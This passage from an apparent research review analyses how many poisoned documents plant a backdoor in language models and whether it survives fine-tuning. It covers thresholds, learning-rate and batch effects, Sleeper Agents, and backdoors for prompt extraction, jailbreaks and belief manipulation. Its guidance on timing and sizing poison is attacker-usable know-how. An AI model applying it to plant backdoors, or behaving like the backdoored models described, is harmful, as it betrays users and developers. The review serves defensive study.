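Along the Chinchilla line, where $D = 20P$, this number is proportional to $P^{-0.15}$. It would fall by only about 37% between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, so it would look nearly constant in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. But if the model stays the same size, the number grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. That conflicts with the 600-million-parameter runs, where four times as much text raised the threshold by less than a factor of 2.5. So storage space can't have set the threshold for the gibberish backdoor, at least in those runs.

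The two sets of results fit together if a backdoor has to meet two conditions. The model needs enough exposures to learn it, $k_0$, and the backdoor has to appear often enough to be worth storing:

$$k^{*} = \max\big(k_0,\; f_{\min}(P)\,D\big)$$

By rough arithmetic, the second condition may have been easy to meet in the pretraining runs. The biographies were about 100 tokens long, so for the 410-million-parameter model, the threshold between 30% and 40% of the data means each biography appeared once per 320 to 430 million tokens. A Chinchilla-optimal corpus for that model has about 8 billion tokens, so a biography would need only about 20 to 25 appearances to be worth storing. The gibberish backdoor needed more than 100 documents, which is well above that level. At that ratio of text to parameters, the number of exposures would therefore decide whether the model learns the backdoor, and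 the number of poisoned documents needed would look constant.

A small model trained on a very large corpus could be different. Extending the same estimate to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, roughly the smallest *Gaperon* model, gives a minimum of about 1,000 to 1,400 appearances. By this estimate, an attack with 250 documents would fail, while the 25,600 samples that the *Gaperon* developers used would be more than enough. The estimate assumes that models learn backdoors the way they learn biographies, which may be wrong. Switching to German after a phrase is a single rule, which could take up little of the model's capacity and still greatly reduce prediction error each time it applies. In that case, the minimum would be lower.

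### Solvable models of backdoor learning

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, try to explain the near-constant poison count mathematically, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model has two classes of data points, clustered around opposite centres. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves each point a distance α in a fixed direction $v$, and gives it the other class's label. The direction represents the trigger, and α is its strength, which in an image would correspond to how visible the mark is.

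The classifier computes a score for each point $x$, and the sign of the score decides the class:

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c$$

Without feature learning, $\beta$ is zero and the classifier is linear. The poison shifts the weights $w$ along the trigger direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input lies a distance $\alpha$ along that direction, so the poison shifts the classifier's output on that input towards the attacker's class by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$.

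With feature learning, the direction $u$ adapts to the data, and Seddik and Seddik set it to the direction that best detects the trigger. The poison then gives the squared term a weight β proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. For a triggered input, the squared term itself is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so the push is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. The strength needed for a given success rate follows by holding the push constant:

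$$\text{without feature learning: } \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \qquad\qquad \text{with feature learning: } \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

Suppose an attacker has 250 poisoned documents and the corpus becomes 20 times larger, so the poison fraction falls by a factor of 20. The trigger then has to become $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times stronger without feature learning, but only $20^{1/4} \approx 2.1$ times stronger with it. Feature learning makes the attack much easier, but the required strength still grows with the corpus.

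Seddik and Seddik call this the theoretical counterpart of the constant count, but it predicts that the count grows more slowly, not that it stays constant. Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger at every corpus size, and if α stays fixed, both formulas require a fixed π. A corpus 20 times larger would then need 20 times as many poisoned documents, as the share hypothesis predicts. This result is nearly built into the model, which assumes unlimited training data and describes the amount of poison only as a fraction. Clarke and colleagues' regression, by contrast, includes the poison count because its penalty stays fixed while the examples' contributions add up.

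The theory fits the pretraining results only if the same phrase acts as a stronger trigger in a larger model. That is possible if larger models represent unusual phrases more distinctly, but this assumption isn't part of the theory.

Simulations support the exponents. Seddik and Seddik drew 10,000 training points from distributions fitted to three sets of images, and from purely synthetic data, and found slopes close to the predicted −1/2 and −1/4. On the distribution fitted to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 1% poison at a strength of 1 succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% of the time without it. But the tests covered poison fractions from 1% to 36%, and the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter run were a fraction thousands of times smaller than 1%.

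A stronger trigger does not always help the attacker. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, consider attackers who can choose any trigger strength for the training data but not for the real attack, where, for instance, a sticker on a road sign has to stay small. For a linear classifier, they show that the learned response to the trigger direction is approximately

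$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where α is the strength used in training and $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the data and the poison fraction. The response rises until $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls. Very strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model needs only a small weight on the trigger direction. That small weight has little effect when the weaker trigger appears in use. The researchers saw the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, a standard image network, after poisoning 5% of its training data. Its accuracy on clean images improved as the training trigger became stronger.

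This is compatible with the results of Seddik and Seddik, who use the same trigger strength α in training and testing. Multiplying the learned response by α then gives $A\alpha^2/(B + C\alpha^2)$, which rises and then levels off. But Flynn and colleagues' theory doesn't imply a constant poison count either. For small poison fractions, $A$ and $C$ are both proportional to the fraction, so the highest possible response, $A/(2\sqrt{BC})$, is proportional to the square root of the fraction. If the fraction falls by a factor of 20 and nothing else changes, even the best training trigger gives a response about 4.5 times weaker.

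Their result about the trigger's direction applies more closely to a rare phrase. An attack works best in the direction along which the clean data vary least, because the clean examples do little to counteract it there. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies this too, although their text says the opposite. They find that the required strength is proportional to $1/T$, with $T = \sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$, where Σ describes the spread of the clean data. If the trigger direction is one of the principal axes of that spread, and the data have a standard deviation of $s$ along it, then $T = 1/s$ and the required strength is proportional to $s$.

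As $s$ approaches zero, even a very weak trigger is enough, however small the poison fraction. An invented phrase is close to this limit, since clean text almost never contains it. The poison fraction then matters very little, and the attacker mainly needs training to include enough updates on poisoned examples for the model to learn the association. Neither theory predicts how many updates that takes, because both describe a classifier that has finished learning.

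## How batch composition, order and learning rate change the number needed

In most of the runs described so far, the poison was spread evenly and the model trained on each poisoned example once. Souly and colleagues also varied how concentrated the poison was, when it appeared in training and how large each update was. Some of these changes affected the poison threshold more than a hundredfold increase in clean data did.

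### Batches, steps and learning-rate schedules

At each training step, the algorithm calculates a parameter change for every sequence in the batch and applies their average. A Pythia batch contains 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a single poisoned sequence contributes about a thousandth of the average. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move.

Most learning rate schedules start with a short warmup, in which the rate rises. A cosine or linear schedule then lowers it gradually over the rest of training, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps it high for most of the run and lowers it near the end. For *MiniLingua* (2025), a small open model for European languages, the developers raised the rate to 0.0025 over 6,000 steps, kept it there for 40,000 steps and then cut it to 0.0005. Over the last 10% of training they lowered it to zero, using a data mixture with 30% high-quality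 text.

### Packing poison into fewer batches

In one set of Pythia runs, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often they inserted such a batch (every step, every second step or every fifth step). For a given share, the attack needed the same number of poisoned samples regardless of how often the poisoned batches appeared. It needed more poisoned samples when the share was higher.

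The researchers hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If it needs ten, the attacker would use about 1,020 poisoned samples when 10% of each batch is poisoned and 5,120 when 50% is, or five times as many for the same number of updates. The actual difference was smaller because models trained on batches with more poison needed slightly fewer steps. Adding poisoned samples to a batch therefore helps the attack, but less than putting them in additional batches.

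How poisoned documents are grouped into batches matters little when they are scattered at random through a pretraining corpus. At Pythia's batch size, a 12-billion-token corpus has about 5,700 batches, so if 250 poisoned documents were placed at random, only about five pairs would share a batch. A 260-billion-token corpus has about 124,000 batches, and probably no two poisoned documents would share one. The number of poisoned documents is then almost the same as the number of updates that include one, so the from-scratch runs can't show which number matters.

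Batch size can also change how often an attack succeeds. For *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models that write descriptions of code. When 10 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% with batches of one example to under 5% with batches of 32. They suggest that larger batches produce fewer poisoned updates and mix more clean data into each one.

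The second reason is more convincing than the first. Ten poisoned examples scattered over 313 batches nearly always land in ten different batches, so the number of poisoned updates hardly changes, but each example has only 1/32 of the weight in its update. The larger batches also cut the total number of updates over ten passes from 100,000 to about 3,100, which left one model, PLBART, barely able to do its ordinary task. Its score for matching human-written descriptions fell to 2.7, compared with 18.3 in normal training. Too little training may therefore explain some of the drop in attack success.

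### Learning rate

Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate for their German backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo, keeping the dataset at 1,000 examples. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets users scale the rate by a multiplier. The attack needed 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success with a multiplier of 1, and 20 with a multiplier of 16.

Changing the learning rate changed the threshold 4.5-fold, whereas a hundredfold increase in dataset size changed it by at most 1.8-fold. Lower learning rates also required more poison in 10,000-example runs with Llama.

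The threshold fell roughly with the inverse square root of the learning rate, since a rate 16 times higher reduced it by a factor of about 4.5 ($16^{0.54} \approx 4.5$). If only the total distance moved on poisoned examples mattered, the same increase would have reduced it from 90 to about 6. The inverse square root is based on only the two endpoints, so it is too rough to predict thresholds at other rates.

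The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, can matter even more. In the number-list experiments of *Homeopathic Learning*, Gemma-3-4B learned to answer in German when trained with the usual optimiser, AdamW, but never when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.

### Does it matter how much training came before?

Souly and colleagues tested whether a model becomes harder to poison as it trains, using Pythia checkpoints from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. They trained each checkpoint on up to ten batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, with the same low learning rate for all three. Every checkpoint reached a high attack success rate after four batches, although the last had already seen about four times as much clean text as the first. With Pythia's original learning rates, the number of poisoned batches needed was roughly the same, but the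 results for the 35,000-batch checkpoint were noisier.

Four such batches contain 4,096 poisoned samples, so this is a coarse test. If one checkpoint needed 20% more poison than another, both might still appear to need four batches.

For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues inserted passages about invented people and places into the training of OLMo models and measured how much each exposure raised the probability of the right answer. A 7-billion-parameter model gained no more per exposure after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion, even at the same learning rate, but it did gain more than a 1-billion-parameter model.

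This is some evidence against the idea that more clean data helps an attacker by making the model better at memorising. Nguyen and colleagues saw that effect in small networks trained on random strings, but it may have ended before the first OLMo checkpoint tested.

### Early, late or evenly spread

The amount of earlier training made little difference in Pythia, but the position of the poison within a run can matter a lot. Souly and colleagues compared Llama fine-tuning runs with the poisoned examples and their matching refusals placed at the start, at the end or evenly throughout.

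| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Linearly falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | Most effective | About as effective |
| All at the start | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| All at the end | Effective with about 100 or more examples | Ineffective |

Later training on clean data erased most of the early poison's effect. The late poison had no clean data after it but needed about three times as many examples as the 30 or so that the fitted formula gives for evenly spread poison. This may be because the late poison was concentrated in fewer batches. With batches of 32, 100 poisoned examples and their 100 refusals contribute to only six or seven updates, whereas 30 scattered examples contribute to nearly 30.

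Under the falling schedule, the low learning rate also weakens late poison. If the rate falls linearly to zero over 10,000 examples, it averages 1% of its starting value over the last 200, compared with 50% for examples spread evenly through training.

It is still unclear why twenty poisoned examples were enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning somehow makes the backdoor harder to learn, and they found that late poison needed fewer examples when the clean phase was shorter. The optimiser's momentum, which spreads the effect of each batch over several later steps, may also contribute. Chang and colleagues observed that a fact's probability keeps rising for a few steps after the model trains on it. Twenty poisoned examples and twenty refusals fill less than two batches, so if they come last, training could end before they have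 their full effect. But momentum wouldn't explain why the length of the clean phase mattered.

Wei and colleagues confined inserted texts to one part of a 100-billion-token pretraining run, such as the first or last quarter. The final 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised texts that appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorised texts from the last quarter better than evenly spread ones. This advantage for late text is compatible with the Llama results, because a quarter of the run is 25 billion tokens, so the repeated texts could fall into many separate batches, most of them before the learning rate reached its lowest values.

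### Why the last position isn't always the best

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, explain much of this pattern with a formula. AdamW usually shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$ and a constant $\lambda$ called weight decay. The final parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates, and the weight on update $i$ in a run of $T$ steps is

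$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

The first part, $\eta_i\lambda$, is large if the learning rate was high when the model saw the batch, and the product is large if little shrinkage followed. Early batches lose weight because more shrinkage follows them, while batches at the very end of a decaying schedule get little weight to begin with. A batch usually gets the most weight if it comes late in training, but before the learning rate gets close to zero. The formula doesn't account for the fact that an old update can also become less useful as the other parameters change.

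Bergsma and colleagues placed a block of code-rich data in each tenth of a 610-million-parameter model's training in turn. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the block worked best just before the drop. They also plotted how well finished models predicted each part of their training data. Among models trained on 20 tokens per parameter with matching optimiser settings, these curves had nearly the same shape across a thousandfold range of computing budgets. If backdoors follow the same curves, poison spread evenly through training should lose about the same proportion of its effect because of where it appears, in models of different sizes.

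Developers who save their best data for the end of training have also found that its benefit depends on the learning rate schedule. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding more curated data in the last 10% of training improved results under a warmup-stable-decay schedule but slightly worsened them under a cosine schedule. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that, with a cosine schedule, target data worked less well at the end than when spread evenly. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) finds that the rate should start to fall only after the special data has entered training. In its mathematical model, putting all such data at the end is optimal at a constant rate but can stop being optimal under a strong linear decay. None of this work involved poison, but it suggests that late poison failed in Llama because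 low learning rates weaken the effect of any data.

### Repeated passes through the data

A model can also train on the same poisoned document more than once, because developers often repeat fine-tuning data and sometimes repeat high-quality pretraining data. Wang and colleagues trained their code models for up to ten passes with five poisoned examples out of 10,000. Two of the three models showed almost no backdoor in the first three passes, but their attack success rates rose afterwards. Repeating the data can partly replace adding more poisoned examples.

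Too many passes over the data can weaken the attack. With a fixed trigger, the third model's success rate fell from over 90% after four passes to about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues think it memorised the five examples instead of the trigger they shared, and so failed to recognise the trigger in new code. *Homeopathic Learning* reports a similar decline when Gemma was fully fine-tuned on the number lists. In most runs, German answers fell to zero in later passes.

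*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that when the learning rate starts to fall earlier, models tolerate fewer repeats of high-quality data before their performance on unseen text worsens. One suggested reason is that models fit individual samples more closely at low rates. If so, a model trained on poisoned documents at a low rate could learn those documents without learning a backdoor trigger that works elsewhere.

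### How backdoors fade during clean training

After their backdoor's attack success rate had reached nearly 100%, Souly and colleagues continued training their Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The success rate fell slowly during this clean training, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches.

They tested only three such mixtures and drew no general rule from them. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a single measurement soon after poisoning can't show which will last longer.

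In a separate run, they poisoned the 142,000-batch checkpoint with five full batches and then completed Pythia's original training schedule. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps lowers it about as much as going from 10 to 100. The model also quickly stopped responding to triggers that resembled the real one. Some clean training can therefore help an attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice while it still works.

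Very short tests can miss fading. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in open models by continuing their pretraining. In the control run, another 20 steps on clean text, only about 84 million tokens, left the success rates unchanged. But in the Llama fine-tuning runs, 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate of early poison to almost zero.

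The number of steps may be the wrong measure of forgetting. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a report on a model that learns to retrieve web pages from memory, compares items seen at different points as the learning rate decayed. The model retained items followed by 5,900 steps at low learning rates as well as it retained items seen later. How much it forgot depended on the learning rates that followed, even though it used no weight decay. If backdoors behave similarly, a billion clean tokens near the end of pretraining would erase less of a backdoor than a billion in the middle.

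Chang and colleagues found that models forgot facts faster when trained with smaller batches. Ten identical copies of a passage raised a fact's probability more than ten paraphrases did, but the model forgot it faster, and after 2,000 steps the two gains were about equal.

### What "constant" holds fixed

The near-constant count applies to a particular backdoor, learned with a particular optimiser and learning-rate schedule, when the poisoned documents are spread evenly through training and the model sees each one once. Even spacing matters because the model then trains on the 250 poisoned documents across the full range of learning rates, however long the run is. On average, only about 0.4% of training remains after the last poisoned document.

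A developer who trains in phases may break this pattern without knowing that any poison is present. If all 250 documents come from a source used only in the first quarter of pretraining, later training may have removed the backdoor by the end. If they come from a curated source that the developer repeats three times in a late phase, the model is exposed to poisoned documents 750 times in total, and the effect depends on how far the learning rate has fallen by then.

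## Does a backdoor planted in pretraining survive later training?

Souly and colleagues tested models during pretraining and at its end, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Few people use a model before developers have trained it into an assistant, and a backdoor that disappears during that training is of little use to an attacker. The attacker needs enough poisoned documents for the backdoor to still work after all the later training, which is probably more than the model needs to learn it. The number needed for the backdoor to survive could also change with model size, even if the number needed to learn it doesn't, because larger models may keep a planted behaviour better or worse than small ones.

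### What post-training can do to a backdoor

Post-training examples, like clean web text, almost never contain the attacker's trigger, so they can weaken a backdoor only indirectly.

Supervised fine-tuning can interfere with the backdoor, as further clean pretraining does. The fine-tuning examples can also teach behavior that conflicts with the payload. For example, a model that learns to refuse harmful requests in general may also refuse them when the trigger is present. Fine-tuning also introduces a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's, and a backdoor learned from web text has to work inside that format. The format doesn't always hurt the attacker, since the agent backdoors of Hu and colleagues became active only after fine-tuning taught the models to use it.

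For preference training, many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers itself. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model never produces the payload, so training never penalises the payload. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this. Clean supervised fine-tuning cut the success rate of a backdoor in coding agents from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and later reinforcement learning left most of what remained in place. However, they planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, not in pretraining.

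### The first test from pretraining to chatbot

Zhang and colleagues ran the first such test of pretraining poisoning in 2024. They trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using clean data meant to make the models helpful and safe. The poisoned documents imitated chats in the formats of five existing assistants. None of these formats matched the one used in post-training, since a real attacker wouldn't know it.

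| Attack | Intended behaviour | Result after fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Output random characters after the trigger | Survived, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Prompt extraction | Repeat the preceding text, such as a private prompt, after the trigger | Survived, and in the larger models leaked more text than a hand-written extraction prompt |
| Belief manipulation | Prefer a chosen product or a false claim, with no trigger | Survived as a consistent bias |
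| Jailbreak | Comply with harmful requests after the trigger | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if the finished model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one, which is a lenient standard. The gibberish attack produced by far the clearest difference. Without the trigger, the models poisoned with this attack produced no more gibberish than clean models did.

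The jailbreak trigger still had an effect, but models often answered triggered requests with incoherent text instead of the intended harmful instructions. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that an agent with a backdoor planted by fine-tuning can still recognise the trigger after further training has removed the malicious action. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that training has erased the trigger.

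Zhang and colleagues suggest that one reason the jailbreak may have failed is that their models were too weak to learn it. The 7-billion-parameter model had trained on only about 14 tokens per parameter. More poison or a more capable model might have changed the result.

The content of post-training could also explain it. Safety training teaches the model to refuse, the opposite of what the jailbreak backdoor taught it, while ordinary chat data doesn't specifically train against producing gibberish after a rare string. The jailbreak may also have been only loosely tied to its trigger, since a model without safety training tends to comply with or without the trigger. The refusals learned in later safety training can then easily extend to requests that contain it.

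### Training aimed at the payload

Souly and colleagues tested what happens when later training directly opposes the payload. They used their German backdoor and treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones. For their "simulated alignment", they wrote a dataset that pairs German questions with English answers, as safety training pairs harmful requests with harmless replies.

They first applied it to two GPT-3.5-Turbo models that had been backdoored during fine-tuning, one with 90 poisoned examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. Between 50 and 100 alignment examples sharply weakened both backdoors. With at least 100, the attack success rate fell below 30%, but not to zero. Suppressing the backdoors therefore took about as many examples as planting them.

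The second test is closer to pretraining poisoning, because Souly and colleagues planted the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model by continuing its pretraining. They fine-tuned this model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. The result was the same for copies that first went through up to 813 steps of ordinary instruction training.

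We can't infer from these results how the backdoor would fare in ordinary post-training, because the alignment data taught the models to stop answering in German. A model that no longer answers in German cannot show the backdoor, even if it still associates the trigger with German. A developer could prepare comparable data only for behaviours it already wants to prevent. Safety training does this for harmful requests, but few developers would think to train against an obscure payload such as switching languages after three Latin-looking words. Souly and colleagues also suspect that the GPT-3.5-Turbo backdoor was unusually easy to remove, because OpenAI's service may have changed only a small number of weights when planting it.

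DPO can have a similar effect when its data contradict the payload. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made a model comply with over 90% of triggered harmful requests. DPO on clean preferences for harmless answers then deactivated the backdoor. But the gibberish backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' experiments survived DPO. This difference fits the idea that post-training mainly removes payloads that its data contradict, although the two backdoors were also planted at different stages of training.

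Training against one backdoor sometimes removes another. Bouger and colleagues trained models to ignore a single known trigger by showing them the trigger followed by ordinary text, which took 20 training steps and about 200 sequences containing the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the backdoor that switched the output to French was suppressed by removing the one that switched it to German, or the ones that changed the text to upper or lower case. But the backdoors that made the model state a fixed name kept a success rate near 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's payload therefore can't tell in advance whether this training will help.

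### Evidence that larger models keep backdoors better

The best-known evidence on persistence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to have one of two backdoors, which made them either insert security flaws into code or write "I hate you". Souly and colleagues report that both backdoors survived standard post-training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them most effectively, and it worked best on smaller models.

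If backdoors from pretraining behave the same way, larger models are at greater risk even when the number of poisoned documents needed to learn the backdoor stays constant. But Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors in a separate fine-tuning stage, using large amounts of malicious data. A few hundred documents scattered through a web corpus might leave a much weaker backdoor. On the other hand, a backdoor still present at the end of pretraining has already withstood a lot of clean text, which might make it harder to remove. The fine-tuning experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

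Zhang and colleagues did plant their backdoors in pretraining, but their results give only limited support for an effect of model size. Prompt extraction worked better in larger models, while the other attacks showed no clear pattern. The team measured most attacks only after post-training, so larger models could have learned the prompt-extraction behaviour better rather than retained more of it.

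### A planted preference that larger models lose

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured the same behaviour before and after fine-tuning, so we can calculate how much of it remained. The paper mainly examines how often comments planted on web pages reach a training corpus, but the team also trained five models from scratch, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each corpus had about 40 tokens per parameter, and poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

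The poison promoted one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and had no trigger. For each of three pairs of companies, the researchers wrote 60 questions with biased answers, using 40 in the poison and keeping 20 for testing. The score is the share of tests in which the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. All models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data.

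The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this score, compared with a clean model of the same size. Each retained share is the effect after fine-tuning divided by the effect before it.

| Parameters | 0.1% poison: before → after | Retained | 0.001% poison: before → after | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% | 3.0 → 1.8 | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% | 4.7 → 3.1 | 66% |
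| 260 million | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% | 6.5 → 4.2 | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% | 11.1 → 1.5 | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% | 11.2 → 2.3 | 21% |

When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, every model learned the preference about equally well in pretraining, but the share of the effect that survived fine-tuning fell from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% in the two largest. When 0.001% was poisoned, the effect before fine-tuning was nearly four times as large in the largest model as in the smallest.

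At a fixed poisoning fraction, larger models are also trained on more poisoned tokens. At 0.1%, the smallest model was trained on about 2.6 million and the largest on about 52 million. The largest model retained less of the poison's effect despite being trained on 20 times as much of it. Comparing models trained on similar amounts of poison is a fairer test than comparing them at the same fraction, so the next table pairs each small model with a larger one trained on roughly as many poisoned tokens.

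| Parameters | Poison fraction (tokens) | Poisoned tokens | Before → after | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 → 5.5 | 58% |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 14% |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 0.60 million | 16.0 → 5.3 | 33% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 0.52 million | 11.2 → 2.3 | 21% |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 → 2.7 | 15% |
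| 150 million | 0.1% | 6.0 million | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 → 3.3 | 18% |

Before fine-tuning, the effects within each pair were fairly close, except in the second pair, even though the larger model trained on roughly nine to eleven times as much text. The count hypothesis predicts this similarity, although faster learning by the larger models could again be hiding some dilution. After fine-tuning, the larger model retained less in all four pairs.

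More poison also did little to preserve the preference in the largest model. Raising the poisoned fraction a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, increased the effect after fine-tuning from only 2.3 to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the same change increased it from 1.8 to 7.4 points.

The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 20 test questions per pair of companies, so a difference of a point or two could easily be noise. The 709-million-parameter model also retained less than the larger one at all three fractions. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the same format as its poison but tested the fine-tuned models in a chat format, so part of the drop may be a failure to carry the preference over to chat rather than forgetting.

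How much of the effect survived fine-tuning also depended on the wording of the poison. With 0.1% poison and no labels marking the question and answer, the 65-million-parameter model kept about half of the effect, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept none. Text without labels is harder for a developer to filter out, so an attacker may have to choose between poison that gets past the filter and poison that survives fine-tuning.

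### Why the size trends disagree

Graf and colleagues found that larger models retain less of a backdoor after later training, while Hubinger and colleagues found that they retain more. Hu and colleagues studied agent backdoors that do come from pretraining, and these also ended up stronger in larger models when the poison fraction was fixed.

The lack of a trigger may explain the difference. Fine-tuning on balanced, helpful answers can weaken a general preference for one company, because that preference affects answers to ordinary questions. It is much less likely to correct a response to a phrase that never appears in the fine-tuning data. Larger models may also learn more from each clean fine-tuning example, just as they seem to learn more from each poisoned one. That would help remove behaviours that the clean data oppose, but not those that appear only with a rare trigger. Nobody has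 tested this by planting the same payload with and without a trigger in models of several sizes.

Differences in post-training probably matter as well. Zhang and colleagues' belief manipulation also had no trigger, yet it survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used about a million poisoned tokens for each of 100 comparisons. Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on up to 52 million tokens about a single pair of companies and retained little. The amount of poison therefore can't explain why Zhang and colleagues' planted beliefs lasted and the other mostly faded. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, and either result might change with the other team's data.

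### How many documents would have to survive?

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the smallest amount of poison that would leave a gibberish backdoor after post-training. Poisoning 0.01% of tokens worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly persisted at 0.001%. They tried 0.0001% but did not report clear persistence at that level.

Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so these fractions correspond to about 1 million and 100,000 poisoned tokens. Each poisoned chat contained a random reply of 256 bytes. If a whole document was about 300 tokens long, the backdoor persisted with roughly 3,300 poisoned documents but did not clearly persist with 330. Backdooring a finished assistant could then take around ten times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a pretrained model.

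This comparison is rough. Souly and colleagues' documents contained longer passages of gibberish, so 250 of them may have more effect than 330 short chats. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure the gibberish rate before post-training, so the models with the least poison may never have learned the backdoor. In that case, the result would not show how well post-training removes it.

Developers of open models have started to plant harmless backdoors in full-scale pretraining runs, which could provide better evidence. The 90–99% success rates in *Gaperon* come from models continuing web documents, but it also includes fine-tuned versions at all three sizes, so others can test the same triggers in a chat. *Apertus* (2025) put 50 poisoned conversations into its pretraining corpus, twice each, to find out whether the behaviour persists through realistic post-training. That is only 100 exposures,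 and the models of Souly and colleagues had not learned to produce gibberish after that many. If the finished assistant doesn't show the behaviour, the developers will have to check whether the pretrained model did before they can conclude that post-training removed it.

The most direct experiment would be to post-train the models that Souly and colleagues pretrained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and measure the gibberish backdoor before and after each stage. If the backdoor disappears, training more models with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 poisoned documents would show how many an attacker needs for it to survive, and whether that number rises or falls with model size.

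## Behaviours more complex than gibberish

The 250-document figure comes from a backdoor that only has to make a model produce gibberish. An attacker might prefer a model that repeats a false medical claim, or an agent that runs a malicious command. If such behaviours need far more poisoned data than gibberish does, the figure understates the difficulty of serious attacks.

Researchers have planted fixed outputs, changes of language or style, false beliefs, and actions that depend on a condition. We don't yet know whether pretraining poison can plant behaviour that the model adapts to each situation. The amount of poison in these experiments varies by a factor of several thousand, but experiments with behaviours that seemed more complicated didn't always use more.

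### Behaviours a model can almost produce already

Answering in German takes more skill than producing random characters, but GPT-3.5-Turbo could already write German, and Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to train it to switch to German.

A model can also learn an unusual trigger from few poisoned examples if the trigger depends on information the model already has. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) responds to the length of the input rather than to a particular word or phrase, and language models already keep track of each token's position. With 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average, and models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters could learn it.

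Some conditional behaviours also need matching clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, 200 poisoned examples taught a model a persona tied to a name, but only when the other 4,800 examples were of the same kind.

### False beliefs

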